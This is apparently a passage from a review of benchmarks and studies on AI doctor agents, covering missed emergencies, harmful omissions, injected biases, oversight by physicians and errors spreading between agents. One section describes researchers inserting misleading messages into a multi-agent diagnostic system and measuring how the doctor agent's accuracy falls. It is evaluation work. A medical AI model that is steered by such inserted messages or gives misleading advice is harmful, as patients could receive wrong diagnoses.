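AgentClinic scores only the diagnosis. SDBench adds the price of tests but gives no false-alarm rate, and neither measures delay.

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests doctor agents on 996 cases from journal case reports, teaching cases and real Chinese online consultations. The doctor agent can order tests and medicines, refer the patient elsewhere and plan follow-up, while the patient agent raises its own worries. Language models judge the care plan against references that physicians have revised, and check whether the doctor agent told the patient anything misleading or harmful.

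Models passed triage and referral in 74% to 93% of the 579 public cases. This is the benchmark's closest measure of missed emergencies, but a model can also fail by choosing the wrong specialty. Nearly every model passed prescribing less than half the time. The simulation doesn't warn the doctor agent about allergies or dangerous drug combinations. It also never returns results for the tests the agent orders, so a false alarm has no consequences. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every part of the test in only 23.4% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure safety alone, because a badly formatted clinical note is enough to fail.

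Measuring unneeded tests requires a standard for which tests were needed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) uses the tests in the hospital's own record and calculates a distance from it:

distance = 1 − both / (both + 2 × extra + missed)

A system's test requests can be scored by their distance from the tests in the patient's record, which rises when the system misses recorded tests or orders extra ones. If the record has four blood tests and the system orders three of them and nothing else, the distance is 0.25. If it also orders two others, the distance rises to 0.63. On 546 hospital cases, the Decision2Care system requested 49.7% of the recorded blood tests, while MIRA-v2, running on Claude Sonnet 5, requested 43.9%. But Decision2Care was further from the record, with an average distance of 0.71 against 0.58. Extra tests may explain this, though Decision2Care also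 requested only 16.6% of the recorded tests for appendicitis. The record is also an imperfect standard, because the comparison treats every test the hospital's doctors ordered as necessary.

Harmful advice is easier to study with complete cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm. Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, the advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing carried that risk in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test. The grading model often counted advice as missing if the system only implied it, so the true share of omissions is probably somewhat lower.

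In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models tested scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by wrong advice. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for wrong advice. An Opus model from Anthropic did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score (0.79), so the ranking of the models is less convincing than the pattern they share.

There is less evidence on unequal performance. Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that should not have affected the advice, such as the patient's past illnesses, and every model did worse. Schmidgall and colleagues found that GPT-4 diagnosed 68.5% of gynaecology cases correctly but only 32.3% of emergency cases, though the emergency cases may have been harder.

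### When more questions help and when they harm

A question reduces harm when it brings out a warning sign that changes what the patient should do. Someone with a headache may not think to mention that it reached full strength within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Once the doctor agent knows this, it should send the patient to hospital. Further questions could make the diagnosis more certain, but they would delay treatment. A confidence threshold is the wrong stopping rule here, because the agent can recognize that the patient needs urgent care without knowing the disease.

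In Murphy and Saenz's experiments, training made the agent ask fewer questions and lowered its reward on high-risk patients. But asking more questions can lead to extra tests, which carry risks and can raise false alarms. One patient in *TeleMedBench* had had surgery for kidney cancer and asked whether postponing a scan could delay the discovery of a recurrence. When the doctor proposed more frequent CT scans, the patient worried about the radiation. The agent has to weigh the risk of finding a recurrence late against the risk of more radiation.

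*TeleMedBench* doesn't time emergencies, but it does count each model's questions. The table shows six of the models it tested.

| Model | Questions per case | Whole care plan passed | Triage and referral passed | Consultations with a misleading or harmful statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.5 | 14.7% | 81% | under 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5 | 30.2% | 86% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.4 | 30.6% | 74% | 24% |
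| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.3 | 38.5% | 87% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 23.1 | 41.6% | 82% | 8.8% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 26.7 | 43.1% | 93% | 54% |

Models that asked more questions made better care plans but were hardly better at triage and referral. Qwen3.8-Max asked almost three times as many questions as GPT-6 Luna and passed about as often. The need for urgent care may often be clear early in the consultation, in which case later questions mostly help with tests, medicines and follow-up.

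Models that asked more questions also tended to make more misleading or harmful statements. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that longer replies give a model more chances to be wrong, but they don't claim that questioning causes the errors. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-Max wrote about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra but made such statements in about 44 times as many consultations. Qwen3.8-27B asked about as many questions as Astra, yet it made misleading or harmful statements in nearly a quarter of its consultations. The models probably differ mainly in how reliable their medical knowledge is.

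### Biased doctors and biased patients

AgentClinic can give its agents any of 24 biases by adding a sentence or two to their instructions. Some are errors of thinking, such as a doctor giving too much weight to a recent case or a patient being sure of their own diagnosis. Others are prejudices about race, gender, education, religion and so on. For instance, a patient agent might be instructed to distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation. Schmidgall and colleagues tested two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, on the 215 exam cases.

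| Bias | GPT-4 accuracy | Mixtral-8x7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 37% |
| Error of thinking in the patient | 48% | 35% |
| Error of thinking in the doctor | 50.3% | 29% |
| Prejudice, average of patient and doctor | 50.9% | 32.7% |

Mixtral's accuracy fell by eight points when the doctor agent had a cognitive bias. In some consultations, the agent fixated on a recent diagnosis and ignored new symptoms. When it had a racial bias, it tended not to order tests that the patient needed. An average accuracy score can hide this kind of unequal care.

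GPT-4's small losses don't show that it is free of bias. In the test of gender bias, it refused to act out the bias in 25 of the 215 consultations, and it may have ignored the instruction in others. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model follows the instruction to act biased, as well as how much the bias affects its diagnoses. It also can't detect prejudices that a model learned in training and shows without instruction.

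After each consultation, Schmidgall and colleagues asked the patient agent to rate its doctor from 1 to 10. Compared with an unbiased patient agent, one that had diagnosed itself rated its confidence in the doctor 4.7 points lower and its willingness to follow the treatment one point lower. Prejudice about education lowered every rating the most. These ratings are weak evidence about real patients, because an agent instructed to distrust the doctor will naturally report low trust.

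Almansoori and colleagues ran similar tests in MedAgentSim. Biased thinking in the patient affected Mixtral and Mistral more than the Llama and GPT models, which fits the AgentClinic result. They chart the results without stating the size of each loss. The charts also show that accuracy varied less between biases after they added memory, step-by-step reasoning and voting. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so neither study shows how current models would behave.

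### Misleading messages during a consultation

A doctor agent may also receive bad suggestions from others, such as a colleague. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five agents, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The doctor agent had ten turns with the patient agent and could order tests from an examiner agent. It could then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. The fifth agent inserted messages such as a suggestion to consider dermatology, particularly cysts.

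The doctor agent gave its best diagnosis after every turn, and the messages arrived at the turns where that diagnosis had changed most. Each message named a specialty and subcategory, which could be right or wrong, and some messages included reasons. Without any message, accuracy was 50% on about 50 exam cases.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right area | 56% |
| Right area, with reasons | 60% |
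| Wrong area | 48% |
| Wrong area, with reasons | 48% |

The best helpful message gained about five cases and the misleading ones lost about one. These figures don't support the conclusion by Liu, Mehta and colleagues that the system was as sensitive to misleading messages as to helpful ones.

The timing of the messages mattered more. In 25 cases, the researchers could insert messages when the doctor agent questioned the patient, when it consulted the specialist, or both. Accuracy without messages was 60%.

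| Message | During patient questioning | During specialist consultation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right area | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Right area, with reasons | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong area | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong area, with reasons | 32% | 48% | 36% |

A wrong message during patient questioning lowered accuracy by 28 points, or seven of the 25 cases. This was a larger loss than in the specialist phase, which the paper describes as the more fragile one. An early wrong message can steer the doctor agent's questions, so the agent may never collect the facts that would correct it, as can also happen when it anchors on an idea of its own. By the time it consults a specialist, it already has most of the facts.

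The paper also reports that correct messages raised accuracy by up to 40 points, but this figure is doubtful. It seems to rest on a baseline of 19%, which is impossible with the 25 cases in that comparison. Four out of 21 is about 19%, and another comparison in the paper used 21 cases, so the researchers may have carried the baseline over from there.

Wrong messages also made the doctor agent order more tests and disagree more with the specialist. When the messages were right, it tended to finish early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. In one case, a patient taking haloperidol had confusion, fever and stiffness, and a message suggested a viral brain infection. The doctor agent followed this suggestion at first, then noticed the haloperidol and returned to neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to the drug.

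Wrong messages seemed to reduce accuracy more for men than for women. With a wrong message, the system correctly diagnosed 37.0% of men and 61.5% of women. But each group had only about 27 patients, and Liu, Mehta and colleagues don't report each group's accuracy without a message, so the men's cases may just have been harder. The messages also came from an agent that knew the correct diagnosis, so its correct hints gave away part of the answer. A human colleague would have to be right about the diagnosis to give such a hint.

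### How agents pass on errors

Agents can mislead one another without any outside message, because each usually works from what the others have written. If a summariser leaves out a symptom, the diagnosis agent reasons as if the patient didn't have it, and the question agent has no reason to ask about it again. The error then looks better supported than it is, because several agents have built on it.

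In the audit by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, agents made unsupported claims about the facts or images in 16.63% of cases, usually at the first reading, and these claims often persisted into later rounds. In one case, an agent chose the correct answer but mistook the label beside a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation. The discussion that followed reinforced the mistake.

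In 28.76% of cases, the final decision gave too much weight to an agent's role, such as senior doctor, and too little to its evidence. In 5.11%, a wrong majority overrode a correct agent. Deference to authority appeared in 35.30% of checks at the first attempt to combine opinions and in 68.75% at the third. Some of that rise may be because the systems and cases that needed three attempts were probably the hardest to settle.

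A natural remedy is an agent whose job is to disagree. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) describes one, the Catfish Agent, based on research showing that structured disagreement helps human teams. A moderator rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced, and this rating determines when and how much the agent intervenes. The more the other agents agree, the more it adjusts its tone. The design is meant to avoid disagreement so aggressive that it derails the discussion, which seems to have happened in Almasoud's debates about rare diseases.

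MAI-DxO also has a challenger, but Nori and colleagues didn't test the panel without it, so the evidence that a challenging role reduces shared errors is suggestive at best. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for a related method, in which one model reviews another's advice. Review reduced harmful advice only when a strong model made the final decision, and teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work. A reviewer with different weaknesses may be more useful than a copy of the same model instructed to object.

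### Advice that waits for a physician

In Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study, the supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but they had to watch every one live, which takes a lot of their time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which questions the patient on its own and gives no individual advice until a physician has reviewed the case.

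The system has three agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent takes a history, forms a differential diagnosis and asks questions to test it. It then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct mistakes. Before the patient sees a reply, a guardrail agent checks it for a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient, such as a test or treatment, and can rewrite it up to three times. When the conversation ends, the third agent writes a SOAP note and a draft message with the diagnosis and next steps. The physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

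Actors played each of 60 cases three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had at most about five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had questioned the patient.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
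|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct disease ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A Gemini model graded the top-ranked diagnoses, but independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses more highly. The figures for withholding advice are less certain because it is hard to define what counts as advice. Raters flagged 10% of g-AMIE's consultations as possibly containing advice but found none that definitely did. One borderline remark was that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

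Each case came with a list of ten warning signs to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean an unsafe consultation. The gap still matters because a supervising physician can't take into account warning signs that never came up in the consultation.

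The comparison favoured g-AMIE because physicians normally explain their thinking and give advice as they go, and those in the study had not been trained to hold this back. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how well the clinicians would do in their usual work.

The reviewing physicians judged that about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a clinically significant edit. For g-AMIE, the plan needed such edits most often (50%). The physicians often added an important test or arranged more urgent care, and they removed invented details. In one case, the system had missed the patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The agent that writes the note bases its assessment on its own summary of the symptoms, so one omission can affect everything after it. Many other edits only shortened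 g-AMIE's long notes.

These corrections improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%. They improved the follow-up plans but tended to make the choice of tests worse. Independent physicians judged that the message to the patient lacked the right edits in 43.3% of cases. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between doctors, and the reviewers had no special training for the task.

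Physicians can also overlook good advice from an AI system. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it. But those using GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate suggestions it had made. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's.

Physicians reviewed a g-AMIE case in about 40% less time than physicians in Tu and colleagues' earlier study took to hold a whole text consultation. Vedadi and colleagues timed the review but not the patient's wait for it. g-AMIE's rules treat a recommendation to seek particular care as individual advice, which must wait for a physician's review, so a patient with an emergency could lose time if nobody reads the note promptly. The reviewing physicians said that the system gave them too few ways to arrange more urgent care or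 contact the patient directly.
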